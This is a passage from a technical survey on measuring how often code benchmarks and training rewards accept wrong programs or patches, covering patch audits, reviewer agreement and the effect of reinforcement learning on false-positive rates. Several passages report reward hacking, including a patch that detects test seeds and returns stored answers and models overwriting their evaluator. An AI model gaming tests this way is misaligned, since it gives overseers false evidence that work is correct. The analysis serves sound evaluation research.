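Checking the stronger suite against a known correct solution before running the accepted programs on it saves work. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the researchers discarded every model-written suite that rejected such a solution. The remaining suites still rejected 83% to 100% of wrong solutions. One correct solution can't reveal every test that wrongly rejects correct programs, but this filter removes the worst suites with little effort.

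Each program that newly fails then needs six checks:

1. Run it several times in the same environment, and drop failures that don't recur. Count timeouts separately, and only if the task sets a time limit.
2. Check that the input is legal, using a validator whose author has not seen the failing inputs.
3. Recompute the expected output with at least three independently written solutions, and with brute force if the input is small enough.
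4. Compare outputs as the task allows, accepting permitted rounding errors and alternative answers.
5. Find the part of the task statement that the program violates. If there is none, the failure shows only that the program and the reference follow different conventions.
6. Count failures by task, and inspect the tasks with the most failures first. One bad expected output can produce a hundred false findings.

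In the sixth check, a test that every program fails may be defective, or the programs may share a mistake. Zhang found that five training runs could all learn the same wrong convention, which produces the same pattern of failures as a broken test.

Some cases will remain undecided, so a report should give the rate with and without them. Zhang's verified-wrong share is 47.57% with the undecided programs included in the total and 49.81% without them. For repository tasks, the third check is usually the hardest because most issues have only one trusted fix, the reference patch.

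## Comparing accepted patches with a reference patch

Most repository issues have only one trusted fix, so researchers can't determine the expected outputs by a vote among trusted solutions. Instead, they run the accepted patch and the reference patch on the same inputs and compare the results. This requires no hand-written expected outputs, and it works on thousands of patches. But even if the two patches behave differently, the accepted one may be correct. Someone still has to judge whether it is, and the published rates of incorrect patches depend heavily on how they judge.

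### From two patches to a verdict

The procedure has six steps:

1. Set up the task's environment twice, once with the accepted patch and once with the reference patch, and check that each patch applies in full. One of Rajan's scripts dropped any part of a patch that did not fit and tested the rest without reporting an error.
2. Set aside patches whose code matches the reference apart from comments and spacing.
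3. Generate inputs that reach the changed code.
4. Run the inputs more than once, and discard those with unstable results.
5. Record the inputs on which the two patches still differ.
6. Decide whether each difference means that the accepted patch breaks existing behaviour or fails to do what the issue asks.

Inputs that reach the changed code are hard to find in a large project. PatchDiff, the tool introduced in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, finds them by tracing the project's own tests. It follows each call from a test to the changed code and takes the first function outside the test files as a target. For up to ten targets, PatchDiff gives a language model both patches and an example of how a developer's test calls the function, and the model writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. On a set of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences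 for 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none. Those generators often failed to run, and produced tests for only 3 and 40 of the patches.

In Rajan's simpler method, a model writes a probe, a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The model also marks the inputs that the issue describes.

Filters for unstable results can miss many of them. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other. A test that fails at random in 5% of runs, whatever the patch, has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row, so PatchDiff would keep it about 46% of the time. Requiring 20 failures with the other patch would remove nearly all such tests, but it would also discard real bugs that appear only intermittently. Rajan runs each probe twice on the reference and drops any input whose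 result changes, which catches outputs that vary on every run but misses many that vary rarely.

Finding no difference between a patch and the reference doesn't prove that the patch is correct. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 381 patches that came from older repair tools and had been labelled wrong by researchers. Generated tests exposed 274 (72%) and missed the other 107, even though the researchers had the reference versions to compare against.

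### When a difference is not an error

Some differences between accepted patches and the reference patch reveal bugs. In one issue from the algebra library SymPy, creating a point with evaluation turned off wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. A tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, and it passed the benchmark's tests. But the patched library then accepted a point that did have an imaginary coordinate, which the reference patch correctly rejects.

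Other differences concern behaviour that the issue doesn't specify. In one issue from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure failed because of the canvas object attached to it. One accepted patch removes the canvas before saving and leaves it empty after loading, while the reference patch keeps it available.

The reference patch can even behave differently from every accepted patch it is compared with. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that adds a flag to a log display to show whether it is following the newest entries. The task statement explains how following works when automatic scrolling is on, but doesn't define the flag when scrolling is off. For an empty log with scrolling off, the reference sets the flag to false, while all 30 of the audited accepted patches set it to true, so a plain comparison with the reference would have counted all 30 as wrong.

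Reference patches also contain unrelated changes and mistakes. Rajan found 15 accepted patches that followed the issue more closely than the reference did. The patches were for tasks from SWE-smith, a collection made by planting bugs in working code. A model wrote the issue text, and the reference patch reverses the planted bug, so the issue and the patch don't always match.

Still, a difference from the reference patch is a good reason to re-examine an accepted patch. Wu and colleagues report that generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 older patches that researchers had labelled correct. On inspection, ten of the 16 were wrong and six were false alarms.

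### PatchDiff's study of 877 accepted patches

The PatchDiff study examined 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three tools, with at most one per tool for each issue.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. The researchers therefore first ran every test file in each repository, and found that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) were wrong, not counting failures on tests of coding style.

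PatchDiff then found a behavioural difference in 260 patches (29.6%). Only 45 of these were among the 68 that the developers' tests had caught, so the two methods mostly find different problems.

One researcher read a sample of 77 of the 260 flagged patches and discussed unclear cases with a colleague. They judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke behaviour unrelated to the issue, 6 fixed the issue only for some inputs, 3 made irrelevant changes that altered behaviour, and 2 contained plain coding errors.

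The study's main estimate is that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong. It assumes that 22 of every 77 flagged patches are wrong, or about 74 of the 260 flagged patches. Adding the 23 patches that failed the developers' tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged gives a total of about 97 of 877. The estimate counts all 51 uncertain patches as correct. The table shows how much the result changes under other assumptions.

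| Share of the uncertain patches that are wrong | Wrong share of flagged patches | Wrong share of all 877 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 11% |
| Half | 61.7% | 21% |
| The same as among the decided ones (22 of 26) | 84.6% | 28% |
| All | 94.8% | 31% |

Sampling error matters less. The 95% interval for 22 out of 77 is about 19% to 40%, which gives a range of roughly 8% to 15% around the headline estimate of 11%. Wu and colleagues prefer to report the counts because the extrapolation depends on how well the sample represents the flagged patches. The 11% is best read as a low estimate because it counts as correct every patch that neither method caught.

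### Accepted patches in training data

In the audit behind the 6.9% figure discussed earlier, Rajan applied the same approach to patches that had already been used as training data. The data contained 5,016 attempts at SWE-smith tasks, and every attempt had passed its task's tests. Rajan recovered patches from 3,973 of the attempts, and 280 of these patches matched the reference. Rajan then probed one non-matching patch per task in 12 projects and got usable results for 873 patches.

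| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| A model judges the patch to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

In the last step, the reviewing model classified 91 of the 169 as harmless, for reasons such as a different output order or a random draw, and 18 as unclear, which left 60 wrong fixes. A second model, run without those verdicts, gave the same verdict on 56 of the 60. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must classify a fix as wrong, compared with the 10.5% mentioned earlier if either one is enough.

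Some of the 60 are serious. One patch stops a login service from checking that a connection is encrypted. Another detects the random seeds that the tests use and returns stored answers for them.

The review left out 361 patches that differ from the reference only on inputs outside the issue. Many of those differences are probably harmless, but a patch that breaks unrelated behavior would also differ on those inputs. Half of the wrong patches in PatchDiff's sample broke unrelated behavior, so the 6.9% figure probably excludes many regressions.

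Rajan also checked two other public training sets. In R2E-Gym, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on an input that the issue describes, and the first reviewer judged 5.4% wrong. The share that differed only on inputs the issue does not describe was 59%, compared with 41% for SWE-smith. Rajan attributes this to R2E-Gym's reference patches being real feature changes that developers could have made in many ways, whereas a planted bug can be fixed in far fewer ways.

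In a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 patches (2.3%) were wrong. That audit used a stricter review and did not follow up eight patches that only one model had flagged as wrong. Counting all eight as wrong would raise the rate to 4.4%. For two of the nine tasks, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same pull request, so a patch could earn the full reward without addressing the issue.

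### Requiring the original code to agree

Zhang and colleagues used a different rule in their audit of SWE-Gym, which they released in November 2026 as SWE-Gym-Verified. They sampled eight patches per task from a 9-billion-parameter model and collected the 1,854 distinct patches that passed. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled each patch without seeing the tests or the reference. When a model called a patch incorrect, it also wrote scripts to demonstrate the error.

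A patch counts as a false positive only if both models label it incorrect and a script provides a counterexample. The script must produce the same output for the original code and the reference patch, but a different output for the accepted patch.

The second-largest-number task shows what this rule catches. Suppose the original code is `sorted(l)[-2]`. The issue reports that it returns 3 instead of 1 on [3, 3, 1], and the reference patch changes it to `sorted(set(l))[-2]`. The table shows three other patches that also return 1 on that list.

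| Accepted patch | Input | Original | Reference | Accepted patch's output | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans for the two largest values, starting both at zero | [-1, -2, -3] | -2 | -2 | 0 | yes |
| Skips one repeated maximum but not two | [3, 3, 3, 1] | 3 | 1 | 3 | no |
| Handles repeats, but returns `None` for a one-element list | [7] | error | error | `None` | yes |

The first patch breaks behaviour that worked before. The original code and the reference patch agree on the failing input, which is good evidence that the behaviour was meant to stay the same. The second patch is an incomplete fix. It fails on an input where the original code was also wrong, so the original and reference disagree and the rule does not count the failure. The third patch meets the execution condition even though the issue does not specify the behaviour, which is why the rule also requires the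 models' judgment.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule misses incomplete fixes, as well as wrong patches for which no runnable counterexample exists. Six of the 22 wrong patches in PatchDiff's sample were incomplete fixes, so the rule could miss many wrong patches. Rajan's audit reviews only differences on inputs that the issue describes, so it can instead miss errors on other inputs.

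By this rule, 484 of the 1,854 patches (26.1%) were false positives. Both models labelled 36.6% correct, and the remaining 37.3% were undetermined. The undetermined patches include 172 that both models labelled incorrect but for which no counterexample worked. Some of these are probably incomplete fixes. Counting all 172 as incorrect would raise the share of false positives to 35.4%.

The false positives were also widespread. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 (52%) had at least one.

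The rate is far above Rajan's 6.9% even though the rule excludes incomplete fixes. This is probably partly because the patches came from a fairly small model before any reinforcement learning, and passes from weaker models tend to be less reliable. The tasks, the search for differences and the reviewers also differed, so one can't attribute the gap to any one cause.

### Two audits of DeepSWE

Two audits of the benchmark DeepSWE show how much the result can depend on definitions. Rajan judged 0.9% of passing patches wrong, while Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5%. Epoch AI says DeepSWE has 113 original tasks across 91 open-source repositories. Datacurve, the company that made the benchmark, says its reference solutions average 668 lines.

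Rajan probed 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on 103 tasks:

| Stage | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differ from the reference on a requirement in the task statement | 542 | 40.3% |
| Two models independently call the patch wrong | 47 | 3.5% |
| A stricter model review confirms it | 12 | 0.9% |

Of the 47 patches that reached the last review, 20 were harmless, 15 remained uncertain, and 12 were confirmed incorrect. All 12 incorrect patches now fail a new test that the reference patch passes.

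TestJack, a system by Yao and colleagues, audits each passing attempt separately. A model splits the task statement into requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It then examines the patch for violations and writes a test for each one it suspects. The test must pass on the reference patch and fail on the accepted patch. A second model rejects any test that checks for something the task statement doesn't require. One test that meets these conditions is enough to refute a patch. TestJack refuted 1,240 of 2,848 passing attempts at DeepSWE tasks.

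The final rates differ by a factor of nearly 50, but TestJack's 43.5% is close to the 40.3% Rajan found before any review. So much of the gap probably comes from how each audit decides whether a difference is an error. Rajan requires three model verdicts against a patch and excludes unsure cases. TestJack requires one accepted test, which can also cover a requirement that the statement only implies.

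The samples differed too. Yao and colleagues used all 113 tasks in version 1.0 of DeepSWE. Rajan used version 1.1 and left out tasks that the maintainers had already fixed or excluded, so the remaining tests were probably better.

TestJack has a rule for implied requirements. If most of a model's passing patches for a task fail the new test, the model counts as skipping the requirement. If more than half of the models skip it, TestJack treats the task statement as underspecified and doesn't refute the patches. The rule is reasonable for the log display, where all 30 patches made the same choice. But it also prevents TestJack from refuting patches with a real mistake if most models make it, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. They applied the rule to tests from a cheaper version of TestJack and found that 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks had underspecified statements.

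That smaller audit examines only a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It refuted 1,822 of the same 2,848 attempts (64.0%). The full audit refuted 1,240, including only about half of those 1,822. The two audits gave the same verdict on about 56% of attempts, compared with about 48% expected by chance. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified task statements. If they are right, the reviewing model accepted many tests for behaviour that the statements don't specify. Some of the full audit's refutations may have the same problem, because they depend on the same kind of review.

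TestJack refuted a smaller share of passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro (29.2%) and SWE-bench Verified (7.6%) than on DeepSWE, probably because DeepSWE's longer tasks contain more requirements that a patch can violate. The SWE-bench Verified rate is also lower than PatchDiff's estimate for older tools.

Some of the refuted patches are also plainly wrong. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the patch had to make a music server store the paths of album images. The accepted patch never created the database column for them, but the one graded test checked only whether a directory scan found the image files. The repository already had tests that fail on this patch, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

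The Machine Herald (2026), in an article written by a language model, reports that Datacurve's own audit found a false-positive rate of 0.3%. If that is the share of wrong patches that pass, it can't be compared with the other two figures, which are shares of passing patches.

Rajan's 0.9% is close to a lower bound, because a patch counted as wrong only if the probes showed a difference and the finding then held up in three reviews. The 43.5% includes real errors that the official tests miss, but TestJack's two versions disagree, so it is unsafe to treat every refuted patch as wrong.

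Rajan also audited Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found 4 wrong passes among 142. Rajan chose most of the 22 tasks because their tests check few of the requirements, so this rate is not typical either.

### How well reviewers agree

All these results depend on reviewers, who sometimes disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

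A kappa (κ) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, Claude labelled 705 of the 1,854 patches incorrect, GPT labelled 1,088 incorrect, and 656 were labelled incorrect by both. The models therefore agreed on 74% of the patches. Chance alone would give 48%, so κ = (0.74 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.50. Claude alone would have put the share of incorrect patches at 38%, and GPT alone at 59%.

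| Reviewers | Patches | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional developers, five per patch (Le and colleagues) | 189 | 0.69 |
| Two human authors (Zhang and colleagues) | 30 | 0.86 |
| Claude and GPT (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,854 | 0.50 |
| Two Claude models on SWE-smith patches (Rajan) | 169 | 0.58 |

The first row comes from *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018), in which 35 developers judged patches from older repair tools. All five reviewers of a patch gave it the same label for 118 of the 189 patches (62.4%), and a majority agreed for 187. However, the developers were asked whether each patch was equivalent to the reference, with both patches in view. This is easier than judging whether a different patch also resolves the issue, so the agreement may not carry over to open behaviour.

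The table also doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. The two authors saw only clear cases from the audit: 15 confirmed false positives and 15 patches that both models had called correct. The models had to label every patch, including those that ended up undetermined. Rajan's models also had a harder set, since every patch already differed from the reference on an input that the issue describes.

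The human check suggests that some of the confirmed false positives were mislabeled. One author judged 10 of the 15 patches incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect. If the 15 are typical, the 26.1% rate falls to between 17% and 21%. The sample is too small for a precise correction, but it shows that even two model labels and an executed counterexample don't establish that a patch is incorrect. The execution proves that the outputs differ, but someone must still judge which output the task requires.

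Agreement can also overstate accuracy when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Rajan had a third reviewer check 40 of the 169 patches, and its agreement with the first reviewer was higher, at a kappa of 0.77. But the third reviewer was a fresh copy of the same model, so both could misread an issue in the same way. Using models from different companies, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

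### Reporting the undetermined patches

An undetermined patch is one that reviewers could not confirm as correct or wrong. Leaving these patches out of the count of wrong patches treats them as correct. The table shows how much each rate would rise if all of them were wrong.

| Audit | Wrong | Wrong or undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff, 877 patches (estimated) | 11% | 31% |
| SWE-Gym-Verified, 1,854 patches | 26.1% | 63.4% |
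| Rajan, 873 SWE-smith patches | 6.9% | 8.9% |
| Rajan, 1,344 DeepSWE patches | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Rajan's rows have narrow ranges because they count many patches as correct that another audit would have classified as undetermined. The SWE-smith audit never reviewed the 361 patches that differ only outside the issue, and the DeepSWE audit dropped a patch from review as soon as one of the first two models didn't label it wrong. The narrow ranges therefore don't mean that those rates are more certain.

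The three tools in PatchDiff's study passed 58.5% of tasks on average. Their true score would be about 52% if every undetermined patch were correct and about 41% if every one were wrong.

Dropping the undetermined patches from the calculation also means assuming that they are wrong as often as the decided ones. There is little reason to expect that, because reviewers can confirm some kinds of error more easily than others. In SWE-Gym-Verified, dropping them would raise the share of wrong patches from 26.1% to 41.6%.

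Patches are also undetermined for two different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some are undetermined because nobody has found an input that shows the suspected error, and more testing can resolve those. Others are undetermined because the issue leaves the behaviour open. For these, it is better to clarify the task statement than to add a test, which would reject patches that implement a different but reasonable behaviour. In the log display task, Yao and colleagues point out that one sentence defining the flag, together with an example for the case with scrolling off, would remove the ambiguity. Patches that models wrote before the change still shouldn't count as wrong, because the task statement didn't yet include that sentence.

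## Why a fixed pool can understate what an optimized model finds

A test suite's false-positive rate depends on the distribution of incorrect programs it is run on. The two-test suite for the second-largest number accepts `sorted(l)[-2]` and rejects `max(l)`. If a model's wrong programs are split evenly between these two, the suite's false-positive rate is 50%. If nine in ten are `max(l)`, the same suite's rate is 10%.

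More generally, let q(x) be the probability that a wrong program from some source is x. Then

P(pass | wrong) = the sum of q(x) over the wrong programs x that the suite accepts

Measuring a test suite on a fixed pool of programs holds q constant, whereas reinforcement learning changes q by making accepted programs more likely. Gupta and Joshi therefore suggest that audits of fixed outputs may understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives, though they add that no study has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

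### How reward changes the distribution

A common description of the goal of training is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

average of r(x) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(x) / π₀(x)) over programs drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

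π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same result for automatically checked rewards, and notes that practical algorithms such as GRPO only approximate this objective.

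When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted program, correct or not, by the same factor, k = exp(1/β). It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

GRPO behaves similarly in theory. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses a version without clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. In each round, the best policy's odds of passing are the starting policy's odds multiplied by about

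exp(1 / (β·√(p(1 − p))))

where p is the pass rate in the previous round. The factor changes between rounds but is the same for all accepted programs on a task. Mroueh also proves that the pass rate settles above its starting value. The proof covers any 0-or-1 reward, so it guarantees more passes but not more correct programs. It also assumes that the model can represent any distribution and finds the best policy in every round, which real training does not achieve.

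### One task before and after training

Suppose a policy's programs for one task are 10% correct, 1% wrong but accepted, and 89% wrong and rejected. Training makes accepted programs 10 times more likely relative to rejected ones, which corresponds to a β of about 0.43.

| Programs | Share before | Factor | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 10% | 10 | 100 | 50.3% |
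| Wrong and accepted | 1% | 10 | 10 | 5.0% |
| Wrong and rejected | 89% | 1 | 89 | 44.7% |

Training raises the false-positive rate from 1/90 (1.1%) to 10/99 (10.1%). The share of passing programs that are incorrect stays at 9.1% (1/11 before training and 10/110 afterwards).

Only the false-positive rate changes, because the reward treats all accepted programs alike. Correct and wrong programs that pass grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, and training favours these over the wrong programs that fail. A factor of 10 raises the odds that a wrong program passes from 1:89 to 10:89. A factor of 1,000 would raise them to 1,000:89, a false-positive rate of 92%.

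Applying a false-positive rate from an old pool to a trained model can correct its score by too little. The trained policy passes 55.3% of the time. With the original false-positive rate of 1.1%, the formula given earlier produces an estimate that 54.8% of its programs are correct. The true figure is 50.3%, so the correction removes about half a percentage point when it should remove five.

### When the wrong share of passes moves too

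Exact reweighting doesn't change, within a single task, the share of passing programs that are incorrect. That share can change when several tasks are pooled, because training increases passes more on some tasks than on others.

Suppose an easy task starts with 50% correct programs and no false positives, while a hard one starts with 1% correct and 1% wrong but accepted. The factor is again 10, and the policy attempts both tasks equally often.

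| | Easy task: pass rate | Hard task: pass rate | Wrong share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 1.9% |
| After training | 90.9% | 16.9% | 7.9% |

The share of passing programs that are wrong is still 0% on the easy task and 50% on the hard one. The pooled share quadruples because the hard task's pass rate rises more than eightfold, while the easy task's can't double. If the easy task had the weak tests instead, the pooled share would fall. Averaging the per-task shares avoids this effect, as long as every task has passing programs both before and after training.

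Real training can also change the wrong share within a task. A neural network doesn't store a separate probability for each program, so an update that makes one program more likely also makes similar ones more likely, including some for other tasks. Suppose the wrong but accepted programs in the worked example follow a simple pattern and grow by a factor of 20, while the correct ones grow by a factor of 10. The wrong share of passes then rises to 16.7%, and the false-positive rate to 18.3%. If instead the correct method is easier to learn, so that correct programs grow by a factor of 20 and wrong but accepted ones by a factor of 5, the wrong share falls to 2.4%.

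A pool collected before training may not contain the patterns a model learns for passing the checker. In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to its usual solutions.

### Rare mistakes and many attempts

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 at a task produces an accepted wrong program. A pool of 20 samples has only a 2% chance of containing one. But 1,000 attempts find at least one with probability

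1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

and 3,000 attempts do so with probability 95%. A training run that draws eight programs on each visit to a task makes 1,000 attempts in 125 visits.

More attempts don't by themselves change the false-positive rate, because the extra programs come from the same distribution, but they do raise the task-level rate. In training, they also give the policy a false positive to learn from. As in the earlier example with four programs, GRPO gives a pass more weight when it is the only one in its group. That weight grows with group size, and a lone pass among eight programs has an advantage of 2.65.

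*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated sampling can greatly increase the share of problems on which a model passes the tests. The small model Gemma-2B passed 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On a subset of SWE-bench, another model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The paper treats any program that passes the tests as correct, so these figures may include false positives and don't show how many of the additional passes are correct programs.

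The formula they use to estimate pass rates also works for false positives. If N samples for a task include C false positives, the chance that k of the samples, chosen at random, include at least one is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

With 2 false positives among 100 samples, the chance that 10 attempts include at least one false positive is 19%. The formula works only when the number of attempts, k, is no larger than the number of samples, N, so an audit of 16 programs per task can't be used to estimate what 1,000 attempts would find without further assumptions.

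### The limits of resampling

One way to use repeated sampling is to keep drawing programs until one passes and return it. The returned program is a random draw from the task's passing programs, so the probability that it is wrong equals the wrong share of passes, however many attempts came before. In the worked example, at most 90.9% of the returned programs are correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* concludes from this that if a stronger model's first attempt is correct more often than a weaker model's accepted programs are, the weaker model can't catch up by resampling, even with unlimited attempts.

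Resampling is also the extreme case of the reweighting above. As β approaches zero, k grows without limit and the policy writes only programs that the tests accept. Every wrong program it writes then passes, so its false-positive rate is 100%, but the share of passing programs that are wrong is still 9.1%.

Across many tasks, the accepted programs become less reliable as the number of attempts grows, because easy tasks usually pass early and later attempts are mostly at hard ones. The paper models this with two types of task, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the tasks, and Llama solves them 87% of the time, compared with 13% for hard tasks. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. The table gives the resulting probabilities for each attempt, assuming all earlier attempts failed the tests.

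| Attempt | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 18.6% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 21.2% | 58.2% |
| Much later | 13.0% | 21.8% | 62.6% |

The false-positive rate is 25% in every row, and the share of wrong programs within each type of task is also constant. Only the mix of tasks changes. If sampling continues until every task has a passing program, 28.4% of the accepted programs are wrong.

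Extra attempts can therefore do more harm than good even if computing is free. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the third attempt in the table has a negative expected value. In the paper's experiments with four models, the best number of attempts was at most five when the harm was four times the benefit. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

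Something similar probably happens during GRPO training. Once the policy always passes a task, that task no longer provides a learning signal, so more of the signal comes from harder tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be incorrect.

### Failure types that the pool lacks

A pool can also miss whole types of failure beyond those that official tests fail to catch. For example, rejected submissions are unlikely to include programs that store the answers to hidden tests, because contestants can't see those tests. A coding agent might write such a program if the repository reveals enough about the tests.

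Failure types absent from the pool raise the false-positive rate in the same way as bugs that the official tests miss. Suppose the suite accepts 1.1% of the wrong programs in the pool and 50% of those with absent failure types. If one in 50 of the policy's wrong programs has an absent type, the policy's rate is 2.1%, nearly double the pool's. If training then multiplies the accepted programs by 10, the rate reaches 17.6%, compared with 10.1% in the worked example.

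Researchers have studied a related problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to an ecologist's survey of species. The types that turn up only once in a sample indicate how many remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimator makes this precise:

chance that the next sample is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of samples

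If 30 failure types each appear exactly once among 1,000 wrong programs, about 3% of further wrong programs from the same source should have a new type. The 3% figure estimates how common the unseen types are, but not how many of the new programs the suite would accept.

Fuzzing varies the inputs to a fixed program, whereas measuring a test suite varies the programs run against fixed tests. The statistical problem and its main limitation are similar. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next input triggers a bug not yet found. If all inputs come from one fixed distribution, the Good–Turing estimator tends to overestimate this risk, so it is a cautious guide to when testing can stop.

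Many fuzzers change their sampling distribution as they run. They save inputs that reach new code and create variations of them, so the probability of finding a particular bug can increase over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the residual risk, and that an engineer who relies on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. Böhme's earlier study found that the estimators worked reasonably well even with an adaptive fuzzer, so the size of the error seems to depend on the setting.

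Correcting for adaptive bias is hard. In 24-hour runs on eight programs, Lee and Böhme tested three estimators meant for adaptive fuzzing. Each estimated the probability of reaching new code, which is an upper limit on the residual risk. One underestimated that probability by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The other two overestimated it, typically by factors of about 70 and 30.

Reinforcement learning is adaptive in the same sense, because each round of rewards changes which programs the policy writes next. The analogy isn't exact, since the policy also earns rewards for correct programs, while a fuzzer searches only for new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that an estimate of residual risk applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. The same condition still applies to any estimate from a fixed sample,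 so a rate measured on 16 samples from the starting policy provides little information about a policy that has since trained on thousands of rewards from those tests.

### Tasks the model cannot solve

If a model never writes a correct program for a task, every reward on that task goes to a wrong program. Suppose the tests accept 1% of its programs and reject the other 99%. If the accepted programs become 10 times as common relative to the rejected ones, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 9.2%, while the share of accepted programs that are wrong stays at 100%.

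GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every program fails, so on a task the model never solves, the policy learns only from groups that contain a false positive. Even if the model solved the task once in 1,000 attempts, 91% of its passing programs would still be wrong.

A static audit can easily overlook these tasks. With 16 samples, there is an 85% chance that no program passes and the task drops out of the average. A pool of human submissions usually contains many correct solutions, so its share of wrong programs may be low even though all the model's own passing programs are wrong.

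Gupta and Joshi describe related experiments in which a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Hacking succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. Overwriting an evaluator differs from writing an incorrect program that passes the tests, but in both cases the model has little other reward to learn from.

### Why a pool may overstate the rate

The false-positive rate can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose that training in the worked example also teaches the model a correct method, so that 90% of its programs are correct, 1% are wrong but accepted, and 9% are wrong and rejected. The false-positive rate has risen from 1.1% to 10%, mostly because the model writes far fewer programs that fail. But the share of accepted programs that are wrong has fallen from 9.1% to 1.1%. If the model also learns to avoid the mistakes that the tests miss, both rates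 can fall below those of the original pool.

Research on a different kind of checker suggests that the two rates can diverge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without seeing the correct answer. On mathematics problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of incorrect solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B (true negative rates of 0.68 and 0.17). The researchers found that stronger models make fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, so their wrong solutions are harder to recognise.

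A stronger model can have a higher false-positive rate than a weaker one and still have a smaller share of wrong answers among those accepted. If the judge accepted every correct answer, and the weaker model were right 20% of the time and the stronger one 95%, then 56% of the weaker model's accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 4% of the stronger model's.

These results are only an analogy for test suites. A model that judges by reading may accept a wrong solution because it is coherent, whereas tests run the program and compare outputs. Zhou and colleagues also compared separate models rather than training one against the judge. Still, a stronger programmer probably makes fewer crude mistakes, such as crashes, and tests may be more likely to miss the mistakes that remain.

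A pool may also contain mistakes that the policy never makes. Ma and colleagues found that LiveCodeBench-style tests missed people's bugs much more often than models' bugs, so a rate measured on human submissions would be too high for a model. Pools of unusually difficult errors, such as TC-Bench, can overstate the rate for the same reason.

Training doesn't necessarily make such mistakes common. At the KL-regularized optimum, no program's probability can grow by more than a factor of k. With a β of 0.1, k is about 22,000, so a program that starts with a probability of one in a trillion ends with at most about one in 45 million. Actual training can exceed this limit, because it only approximates the optimum and some recipes have no KL penalty. But a policy is unlikely to learn a mistake that it almost never makes and that resembles nothing it gets rewarded for.

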